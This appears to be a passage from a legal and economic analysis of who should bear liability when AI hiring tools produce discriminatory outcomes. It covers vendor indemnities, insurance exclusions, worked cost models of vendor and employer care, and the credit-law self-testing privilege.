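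Archstone's argument has some merit for an employer that buys a model it can't inspect. But one purpose of holding a company liable without fault is to give it an incentive to check what it buys. A full indemnity from the vendor would remove much of that incentive, though perhaps not all, since the company would still face the lawsuit and the risk that the vendor can't pay.

The Ninth Circuit allowed a narrower kind of recovery. Two disabled people had sued Los Angeles over a bus facility, and the city sought payment from the contractors responsible for designing and building it. Judge Milan Smith (2017), in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services, et al*, held that federal disability law did not bar the city's claims, because the city wanted the contractors to pay only for violations they had caused. He treated the claims as contribution even though the contracts called it indemnity.

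Smith reasoned that a city usually can't design and build such a facility itself, so it may be able to do little more than require its contractors to follow the law. If the city couldn't enforce that requirement, the contractors would have less reason to comply. But the city couldn't make a contractor pay for the city's own failure to adopt proper policies or supervise the work.

Some later housing decisions draw a similar line. Trauger (2024), in *George v. Overall Creek Apartments, LLC et al*, dismissed an apartment developer's indemnity claim against its architect but allowed the contribution claim to proceed. She allowed the breach-of-contract claim only to the extent that it sought the architect's share. In a 2023 New York case that she followed, companies that had settled a housing lawsuit for $750,000 could pursue their architect for contribution. Other district courts have rejected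 both indemnity and contribution claims.

### What remains unsettled for AI vendors

None of these indemnity cases involved hiring software or Title VII. If courts apply the Ninth Circuit's approach, an employer could probably enforce a vendor's promise to pay for faults in the vendor's model, but it could not recover for its own choice of cutoff or its failure to monitor the results. Under the Fourth Circuit's approach, a promise to cover all of the employer's discrimination losses might be unenforceable. It is less clear how that court would treat a promise limited to the vendor's share, because it did not decide whether true contribution claims are allowed.

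Dividing the loss is also harder for a model than for a building. An expert can often trace a narrow doorway to the architect's drawing, but a low impact ratio may result from the model and the cutoff together. Experts would have to argue over the 70% and 30% shares in the earlier example, and they would need access to the model and the employer's records. If the contract pays only for the vendor's negligence, the employer must also prove that negligence, which the applicants did not have to do.

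Courts may be more skeptical when a vendor tries to make the employer pay. Smith warned against shifting liability to "a party lacking the power to remedy the violation." This reasoning could bar a vendor that is itself liable from using a broad indemnity to recover losses caused by a model the employer can't retrain. The vendor could still argue that the employer should pay for losses caused by the employer's own settings.

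Colorado's ban on clauses that shift liability for discrimination takes effect in January 2027. A clause like Viventium's could then be partly unenforceable there, although a customer in another state might still have to honor it.

### What insurance covers

Employment-practices liability insurance covers an employer against many claims by workers and job applicants, including claims of discriminatory hiring. A policy that covers discrimination and does not mention AI should normally cover a rejection by software as it covers one by a recruiter. State law may limit this protection for intentional discrimination. New York's insurance regulator, for example, has allowed insurers to cover disparate impact but not disparate treatment.

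Legal fees usually count toward the limit of these policies. If the employer in the example has a $1 million policy and spends $300,000 defending the case, only $700,000 remains for the judgment. The employer owes the other $1.3 million, plus its deductible, before it recovers anything from the vendor. An insurer that has paid may try to recover from the vendor in the employer's place, but it generally has no greater rights than the employer had, so the $200,000 cap would still apply.

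An indemnity can also leave the employer without coverage. Employment-practices policies often exclude liability that the employer accepted by contract. If the applicants sue only the vendor, the employer owes money because it promised to indemnify the vendor, so its insurer might refuse to pay, even though it would have covered a lawsuit against the employer over the same rejections.

Vendors commonly buy technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers claims that a product or service failed and caused a financial loss. Some of these policies exclude discrimination claims. A vendor's employment-practices policy may not cover those claims either, because it mainly covers claims by the vendor's own workers and job applicants, and the people its product rejected were applying for jobs with its customers.

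Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance. It removes coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A vendor whose main product is a trained model would get very little coverage from a policy with that exclusion, and its customers might not know that insurance no longer backed its promise to indemnify them.

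In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. They apply only to generative AI, so they could affect a résumé ranker built on a large language model but not an older scoring model. They probably have little effect on hiring claims, because general liability policies often already exclude employment discrimination. Neither Berkley nor Verisk wrote its exclusions for employment-practices insurance, so for now they are a greater risk to vendors than to employers, but an employer's insurer could add similar wording at renewal.

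### Whether bargaining makes the legal rule unimportant

Whether the law makes employers or vendors liable might matter little if they can move the cost by contract. Chang relies on such bargaining to defend agency liability and writes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with more than ten thousand customers, but his only citation for this is the Mobley plaintiffs' complaint. An older version of Workday's *Master Subscription Agreement* used the heading "IP Indemnification," which suggests a promise about patents and copyrights, not discrimination.

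Some customers get different terms. The City of Chandler's *Signature Document* (2025), part of the city's contract with Workday, gives a public-sector addendum priority over the standard agreement. A large employer might negotiate a higher liability cap, a right to test the model or a promise that the vendor will carry insurance. The initial legal rule may matter less to a customer with that much bargaining power, as long as the vendor can pay and a court will enforce the agreement.

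Small deployers are unlikely to get these terms. If a clinic pays $6,000 a year for hiring software under a contract like HireVue's, the vendor's liability to the clinic is capped at $6,000. An applicant's claim against the clinic could still cost as much as a claim against a much larger employer. A cap based on fees therefore gives the least protection to small customers, who are also less able to afford a judgment.

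Even terms that a customer has read may change. HireVue reserves the right to change its agreement at its sole discretion, and changes take effect for existing customers 15 days after it posts the new version. Customers must sign up to be notified of changes. Another clause requires both companies to sign any amendment, so a customer could contest a change, but probably only in confidential arbitration. Viventium can also change its AI terms on its own, and it treats continued use of an AI feature as acceptance.

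When a vendor is insolvent, the initial liability rule matters even to a customer with a generous contract. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example agreed to an uncapped indemnity but has only $500,000 and no insurance. If the law lets the applicants sue the employer, they can collect the full $2 million from it, and the employer absorbs whatever the vendor can't reimburse. If the law makes only the vendor liable, the applicants collect at most $500,000 and lose the rest. No agreement between the two companies changes this unless it also gives the applicants a right to payment, and HireVue's agreement expressly denies outsiders any right to enforce it.

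A vendor's risk of insolvency also grows with the number of customers that share its model. If one faulty model leads to judgments against fifty employers, all fifty will ask the vendor to honor its indemnity at about the same time, and the vendor may be unable to pay them all even if it could easily pay one.

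## What each rule leads developers and deployers to do

Liability rules affect what companies do before anyone sues. A company has much more reason to prevent a disparity if it expects to pay for it than if it expects someone else to pay. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for pollution and for accidents such as car crashes. Their methods also suit screening products, because the vendor and the deployer can each reduce a disparity but would each prefer that the other do it.

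### Two parties who can each take care

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes an accident that two parties can each make less likely. Let *x* and *y* be what the two spend on care, *p*(*x*, *y*) the probability of an accident, and *h* the harm it causes. The aim is to minimize

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *h*.

A precaution is worth taking if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Some harm usually remains even when the developer and the deployer both take proper care, because preventing the rest would cost more than the harm it prevented.

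In Shavell's model, the second party is the victim, such as a pedestrian. A victim who can't recover damages bears the loss and so has a reason to be careful. With a screening product, the developer and the deployer can both take care, but the loss falls on applicants, who can do almost nothing to avoid it. A deployer excused from liability therefore has little reason to be careful.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor trains its own model and sells a résumé-ranking product to 100 employers. Over a year, unjustified disparities cost the applicants at each employer a combined $40,000 on average. The vendor can spend $600,000 to find a less discriminatory model, which halves the harm at every employer. Each employer can spend $6,000 to monitor its results and correct its own settings, which halves whatever harm remains there.

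| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Vendor only | $0.6 million | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Employers only | $0.6 million | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Both | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $2.2 million |

The first precaution saves $2.0 million, whichever side takes it. The second saves only $1.0 million because less harm is left to prevent, but that is still more than the $600,000 it costs, so the best outcome is for both sides to act.

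### Each rule without bargaining

Assume for now that the liable company always pays for the harm and that the vendor and employers can't make deals with each other.

If only employers are liable, each will spend $6,000 on monitoring, because that cuts its expected liability from $40,000 to $20,000. The vendor won't fix the model, because it pays for none of the harm. Across all employers, the cost of monitoring and the remaining expected harm is $2.6 million.

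HUD's third-party model defense would reverse this if applicants could sue the vendor. The vendor would fix the model, but the employers, now excused from liability, would stop monitoring, so the total would again be $2.6 million. If applicants could not sue the vendor either, neither the vendor nor the employers would act, and the total would be $4.0 million. HUD was right that holding a model's maker liable can help everyone the model affects, but its proposal would have removed the employers' reason to take precautions.

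An equal split of the damages doesn't get both sides to act. If the employers are already monitoring, the fix would save $1.0 million in damages, but the vendor would keep only $500,000 of that, which is less than the fix costs. If the vendor has already fixed the model, monitoring would save an employer's applicants $10,000, but the employer would keep only $5,000 of that and would have to spend $6,000 on monitoring.

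The vendor usually decides first, before release, and it pays less if it leaves the work to the employers who buy its product. If it fixes the model, the employers won't monitor, and the vendor pays $600,000 plus half of $2.0 million, for a total of $1.6 million. If it does nothing, the employers will monitor, and the vendor pays only $1.0 million.

No other fixed split solves the problem, because each side would have to bear at least 60% of the harm, which adds up to 120%. A fine on top of compensation could supply the remaining 20%. Under agency liability of the kind Mobley seeks, applicants could sue either company for the full loss, and federal law gives the company that pays no right to contribution from the other. This could produce the same result as an equal split, since each side would expect to pay half if applicants sued the vendor half the time.

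Fault-based duties work better. Suppose the law requires the vendor to fix the model and each employer to monitor, and makes a company liable only if it neglects its duty. If employers monitor, a vendor that skipped the fix would save $600,000 but owe $2.0 million. An employer that skipped monitoring would save $6,000 but owe $20,000. The vendor and employers therefore all meet their duties, and the total cost of precautions and remaining harm is $2.2 million. But companies that meet their duties owe nothing, so applicants bear the remaining $1.0 million of harm.

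Two other rules achieve the same total and also compensate applicants. Under one, the employer always pays the applicants but can recover the money from a vendor that neglected to fix its model. The vendor fixes the model to avoid that claim. The employer still pays for the harm that remains, so it monitors too. A court has to judge only the vendor's care, which fits Shavell's finding that courts can get both parties to take proper care if they can determine the proper level of care for at least one of them.

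The other rule divides damages by relative fault, as Colorado will from January 2027. Suppose a court charges the whole loss to whichever side was careless and splits it equally if both were careful. If employers monitored, the vendor would pay $1.1 million in total with the fix and $2.0 million without it. If the vendor fixed the model, an employer would pay $11,000 if it monitored and $20,000 if it didn't. Colorado's act does not prescribe this formula, and a court that always divided damages equally would bring back the problem with an equal split.

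| Rule | Closest real example | Who acts | Total cost | Applicants' unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only employers liable | Title VII, if it does not cover vendors | Employers | $2.6 million | $0 |
| Only the vendor liable | HUD's defense, if applicants can sue the vendor | Vendor | $2.6 million | $0 |
| Nobody liable | HUD's defense, if they can't | Nobody | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Equal split | Agency liability, if applicants sue each side equally often | One side | $2.6 million | $0 |
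| Each side liable only for carelessness | EU AI Act, with fines instead of damages | Both | $2.2 million | $1.0 million |
| Employer liable, with recovery from a careless vendor | A vendor's enforceable promise to pay for its own faults | Both | $2.2 million | $0 |
| Shares set by relative fault | Colorado's 2026 act | Both | $2.2 million | $0 |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to the whole AI supply chain and warns that leaving any party "without exposure invites under-investment by that party." That is correct, but the equal split shows that some liability may not be enough, because a company has a financial reason to take a precaution only if it expects to lose more without it than the precaution costs.

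### Paying the vendor for the fix

Employers that bear all the liability can offer to pay the vendor for the fix, which would save each monitoring employer $10,000 and cost the vendor $6,000 per customer. If the vendor made the fix and raised its annual price by $8,000, each employer would gain $2,000 and the vendor would gain $200,000 in total. Both sides would then be taking care, even though only the employers are liable.

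*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the general argument with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The third steer destroys $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give it up, so he forgoes $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth the extra $3. Liability affects how much money each man ends up with but not the number of cattle.

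This result depends on bargaining being free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption." People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. A vendor and its customers already have a contract, so a deal between them is at least possible. If the law made only the vendor liable, the vendor could offer employers a discount of between $6,000 and $10,000 for monitoring. But if neither company were liable, applicants would have to pay them to take care. Most applicants don't know which product scored them, so bargaining can't correct a rule that excuses both companies.

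Even between the vendor and its customers, a deal may fail. If the vendor asked for voluntary payments of $8,000, it would need 75 of the 100 employers to agree, and each would prefer to let the others pay for a fix that improves everyone's model. The vendor can avoid this by raising the price for all customers, but assuring them that it made the fix is harder. If the law made only the vendor liable, the vendor would instead find it hard to check that 100 employers were monitoring.

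Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest that when bargaining is costly, the law should place the cost of a harm on whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, if that is unclear, on whoever can most cheaply persuade the best-placed party to act. In the example, the two precautions cost the same, so the first test does not settle who should be liable. The second test may favor holding the vendor liable if it runs the product, since it can require monitoring in its standard contract and see some of what its customers do. It may favor holding deployers liable if the product has a few large customers that can insist on evidence of a fix.

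Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed count the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as reasons to give someone a legal right. They also note that the law makes some rights inalienable, meaning that the holder can't sell them. Protection against job discrimination is largely such a right, because an employer can't pay applicants in advance to give it up. Comparing costs can help in choosing how to prevent discrimination, but not in deciding whether applicants deserve protection.

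### When a deployer's liability reaches the developer

Deployers can also pressure a vendor by leaving. Suppose each employer gains $25,000 a year from the product after paying a $10,000 fee. An employer that bears all the liability spends $26,000 on monitoring and expected damages, so it would drop the product. The fix would reduce that cost to $16,000, and the employer would stay. The vendor would therefore spend $600,000 on the fix to keep $1.0 million in fees, without any negotiation.

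*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) studies this kind of pressure in medicine, where a 2024 federal rule bars federally funded health-care providers from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI firm chooses how accurate its product is for two groups of patients. Accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data about it. A physician then decides, patient by patient, whether to consult the product. The physician is liable if the product is less accurate for the disadvantaged group and the physician follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group.

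As liability rises, the physician first consults the product less often for disadvantaged patients. Once liability is high enough, the firm improves the product for them, and use recovers. The share of disadvantaged patients for whom the physician consults it is

2*a* − 1 − 2*k* − 2(1 − *a*)*L*,

where *a* is the product's accuracy for that group, *k* the net cost of consulting it, and *L* the weight of liability in the physician's decision. Both *k* and *L* are fractions of the benefit of correct treatment. Take *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.05 as invented values. Without liability, the share is 50%. With *L* = 0.5, it falls to 30%. If the firm then raises accuracy to 0.9, matching the other group, this source of liability disappears and the share rises to 70%.

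An employer could not respond in quite the same way, because using a hiring model less often for Black applicants than for white applicants would itself be disparate treatment. The employer would have to drop the product for everyone. The vendor would still face similar pressure, because it would lose sales.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less encouraging result about rules that apply only to deployers. They assume that a developer first makes a general-purpose model safer, and a specialist then adapts it and adds more safety. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share. The table shows a simple version with invented numbers, in which each company earns revenue equal to the product's final safety and has a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

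| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the specialist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Requiring only the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.9 makes the product less safe than having no rule. Because the specialist must reach 0.9 anyway, the developer stops contributing. With suitable requirements for both companies, safety rises and each earns more than it would without regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

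The two models differ mainly in what deployers can do. The physician can decline to use the product, which costs the developer money. The specialist keeps buying as long as it makes any profit, so the developer can leave almost all the work to it. Rules for deployers alone are therefore more likely to change what developers do when deployers can easily switch products. The backfiring result also depends on safer products earning more. If customers won't pay extra for a less discriminatory ranking, an unregulated developer may already be doing nothing about disparities, in which case a weak rule for deployers can't reduce its effort.

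### When most harm goes unpaid

In practice, companies pay for only part of the harm they cause. If an employer causes $40,000 of harm to 200 applicants, each loses $200 on average, which is too little to justify a lawsuit even if they know about the disparity. Suppose the employer expects to pay for only 10% of the harm. Spending $6,000 on monitoring to prevent $20,000 of harm would then save it only $2,000 in expected damages, so it would not monitor. Monitoring would be worthwhile only if the employer expected to pay for at least 30% of the harm.

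One remedy, which Shavell describes, is to divide damages by the probability that the company has to pay. If that probability is 10%, a company that caused $20,000 of harm would owe $200,000. Title VII rules this out in disparate-impact cases because it does not allow punitive damages in them.

Discrimination may be easier to detect across a vendor's whole customer base than at one employer. If group lawsuits made a vendor pay for 40% of the harm, while separate employers paid for only 10%, the fix would be made if only the vendor were liable but not if only the employers were. But this advantage depends on usable records. The plaintiffs in Mobley's case have found a large group of applicants but apparently lack data on their ages.

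Shavell notes that regulation may work better than lawsuits when discovering harm takes government effort. An inspector doesn't have to wait for an applicant to suspect discrimination before checking whether a vendor tested its model. This advantage disappears if the regulator relies on complaints, as New York City largely did.

The totals above leave out the cost of lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that delivering a dollar to an accident victim costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses. If employers alone were liable and compensated every applicant, that would add $2.0 million to the $2.6 million total, making it $4.6 million, more than the $4.0 million cost of having no liability. This comparison is probably too pessimistic about liability, because the threat of a few lawsuits can make many companies careful and because the comparison assigns no value to compensation itself. Still,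 litigation costs are a reason to prefer rules that prevent harm over rules that mainly compensate for it.

### Vendors that can't pay and buyers that can't tell

A vendor with few assets may have no reason to make the fix, even if it alone is liable. If we treat the expected harm as a certain bill, a vendor with $1 million would lose everything either way. It would owe $4.0 million without the fix, and with the fix it would spend $600,000 and still owe $2.0 million. Only a vendor with more than $2.6 million would gain from fixing the model.

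When a party can't pay for the harm it causes, one response Shavell lists is to make another party liable if it has some control over the first. Deployer liability does this, because employers choose the vendor and could insist that it carry insurance. Insurance preserves the vendor's incentive to take care if the insurer can see whether the vendor fixed its model and charges less for a fixed one. If the insurer can't see this and covers the whole loss, the fix saves the vendor nothing. Insurers usually deal with this by covering only part of the loss.

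Employers face a similar problem when choosing between two products that look the same. If one vendor charges $6,000 more to recover the cost of a fix, employers that can't verify the fix will probably buy the cheaper product. Checking is harder because deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out.

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that no single company can see enough to audit a whole hiring system, even if all the companies cooperate. In their example, software that extracts information from résumés may show no bias on its own but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and cutoff.

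The cause of a disparity may be hard to find, but the disparity itself is easier to measure. An employer that knows applicants' groups and outcomes can calculate an impact ratio without understanding any of the system's components. Liability for results requires only that measurement and the evidence for any justification. Rules based on fault also require identifying the cause, which companies have an incentive to dispute. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that unless companies disclose who supplied what, developers and deployers may each blame the other while the problem continues.

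### Mistakes by courts and paperwork

Fault-based rules can still work when courts make a fair number of random mistakes. Suppose courts wrongly blame a careful company 20% of the time and wrongly excuse a careless one just as often. With employers monitoring, a vendor expects to pay a total of $800,000 if it makes the fix, including the cost of doing so, and $1.6 million if it doesn't. The fix remains the cheaper choice until courts are wrong about 47% of the time. Mistakes can also lead companies to take excessive care to avoid being blamed unfairly.

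A court's mistake does more damage when the vendor can predict it. If courts accept an outside certificate as proof of care, and the vendor can get one for $20,000 without changing its model, it will buy the certificate instead of fixing the model. If each employer can also satisfy its duty with a $500 form, the total cost is $4.07 million, slightly more than with no rule.

Something like this may be happening in New York City. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 bias audits filed under the city's law, which found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. They add that when several vendors supplied a system, the law doesn't make clear which part the auditor must examine. An annual audit may also describe a model that the vendor has since replaced. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a flaw in one model update can spread to many products built on that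 model.

Testing is more likely to reduce disparities when its results could change someone's decision. An employer can use the impact ratio for each job, calculated at its own cutoff, to decide whether to change the cutoff or ask the vendor for another version. A general description of the training data rarely helps with that decision, though it might help an investigator later.

Companies can also improve a metric without helping applicants. In the earlier hiring example, lowering the cutoff from 70 to 40 raised the impact ratio from 0.56 to 0.83. If the employer then rejected all the additional applicants after a brief interview, it would keep the higher screening ratio without hiring any more women.

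### Why a company may prefer not to test

Testing can create evidence for plaintiffs. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.6 may reduce the disparity but still be sued over past applicants or over any disparity it couldn't remove, and its own test report may be the best evidence against it.

The table compares an employer's expected costs with and without monitoring. As before, monitoring costs $6,000 and reduces harm from $40,000 to $20,000. In the first row, the employer pays for harm 10% of the time, or 40% of the time if plaintiffs can get its test results. In the second row, these figures are 40% and 80%.

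| Chance of payment without test results | No monitoring | Monitoring, plaintiffs can get the results | Monitoring, results protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |
| 40% | $16,000 | $22,000 | $14,000 |

In both rows, an employer does better by not monitoring if plaintiffs can obtain the results. In the first row, this would be true even if monitoring were free. Protecting the results leads the employer to monitor only in the second row, where it already had a substantial risk of paying. If enforcement is weak, protecting the results makes monitoring less risky for the employer but still not worthwhile.

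Another approach is to count a lack of testing against a company, as California's regulations can. Suppose this raised the chance of paying to 40% for an employer that hadn't tested, the same as for an employer with discoverable results in the first row. The employer would then expect to pay $16,000 without monitoring and $14,000 with it, so it would choose to monitor. Because this rule makes not testing more expensive, it could be unfair to a small employer whose vendor refuses to supply the data.

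Companies may avoid collecting demographic data, as they avoid tests, because a plaintiff will struggle to prove a disparity without it. They may also have better reasons, such as protecting applicants' privacy or avoiding the suspicion that recruiters considered race. An employer can address both concerns by keeping the data away from recruiters and using it only for testing.

### The self-test privilege in credit law

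US credit law tries to make testing less risky. A 1996 statute gave lenders a privilege for certain tests of their own compliance, and the Federal Reserve Board and HUD wrote matching rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. The text of the credit rule appears in the CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The privilege applies if:

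- The lender tests voluntarily, and specifically to check its compliance with the credit act or its regulation.
- The test produces information that the lender could not get from its loan files or similar records.
- If a violation appears more likely than not, the lender takes suitable steps to correct the likely cause and its effects.

If the test meets these conditions, government agencies and applicants can't obtain or use the results to prove a violation of the credit act. They can still ask whether, when, and how the lender tested. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or relies on them in its defense. Once someone has proved a violation, or the lender has admitted one, a court can use the results to decide the penalty or remedy.

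The privilege suits lenders that send out testers, such as pairs of fictitious borrowers who differ only in race. It is much less useful for checking a scoring model. The natural test is to calculate approval rates by group from past applications, but the official commentary excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender might be able to protect a test that runs invented applications with different names through its model. That test would show whether names affect the score, but not whether the model's use of credit history excludes more Black applicants than necessary. BankersOnline, a trade publication, described the protection under the original rules as limited and very hard to qualify for.

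The privilege covers only tests that a lender conducts or authorizes, so it probably does not protect a vendor that tests its model on its own initiative. It also does not apply in a lawsuit filed only under a state's fair lending law. Title VII has no equivalent privilege, although attorney-client privilege can protect some tests, as it protected Workday's.

The credit rule's value has become less certain. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that, since July 21, the credit act's main regulation has expressly excluded disparate impact. A lender that finds an unintended disparity now has less to fear from federal agencies under that act. But a test for disparate impact may no longer count as a test of compliance with the act, so the privilege might not cover it, and state officials could still seek the results. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback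 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29 to challenge the change.

The privilege's best feature is that it requires companies to correct likely violations in return for secrecy. An ordinary legal privilege would let a company hide a bad result and change nothing. A deployer that bought its model might have trouble complying, though, because the correction may depend on its vendor.

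### Withdrawing products and adjusting the numbers

Liability can lead companies to improve a product or to stop using it. Industry commenters warned HUD that the risk of lawsuits could make credit and insurance less available.

It is sometimes better for an employer to stop using a product. Suppose the vendor has fixed its model, and the product saves one employer $12,000 a year in recruiters' time. Leaving aside the vendor's fee, monitoring costs $6,000 a year and the product still causes $10,000 of harm, so the costs exceed the benefit by $4,000. Under a fault-based rule, a careful employer pays only for monitoring and keeps using the product. If it also had to pay for the harm, it would stop. Shavell describes this as a general weakness of fault-based rules, which control how carefully people act but not how often they do something risky.

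But withdrawing the product doesn't eliminate all the harm. If recruiters working alone would cause $15,000 of unjustified harm, applicants are better off with the monitored product. Discrimination law covers those recruiters too, but their decisions may leave less evidence than a model's scores. If plaintiffs can win cases about software more easily than cases about recruiters, employers may return to a process that discriminates more but exposes them to less liability.

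A rule that requires equal results can also have unwanted effects. Luan and colleagues find that requiring a medical product to be equally accurate for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group can leave both worse off. Accuracy costs more to achieve for the disadvantaged group, so the firm may comply mainly by making the product less accurate for the advantaged group. If physicians also earn money each time they use the product, they may use it when it isn't worth its cost to the patient. They also find that if the harm to physicians' reputations from using the product outweighs what they earn from it, disadvantaged patients gain from the requirement and only the advantaged group loses. The result is a reason to check how a product's users are paid, but not a general argument against reducing disparities.

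Like the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII, HUD's 2019 proposal warned that liability for small disparities could push companies toward quotas. That risk is greatest when courts can't reliably tell a justified disparity from an unjustified one. An employer that needs licensed truck drivers should be able to justify requiring the license, even if the requirement produces an impact ratio of 0.7. If it expects to lose in court anyway, it may drop a useful requirement or favor applicants from one group.

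A duty to search for a less discriminatory model creates less of this pressure, because a company can meet it by searching reasonably, whatever ratio results. A rule that automatically cleared every company with a ratio of at least 0.8 would create more, because a company at 0.78 could be cleared by making a small adjustment. But since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from altering test scores or using different cutoffs because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that asked its vendor to add five points to every woman's test score would reduce its risk of a disparate-impact claim, but it would commit a much clearer violation of the statute.
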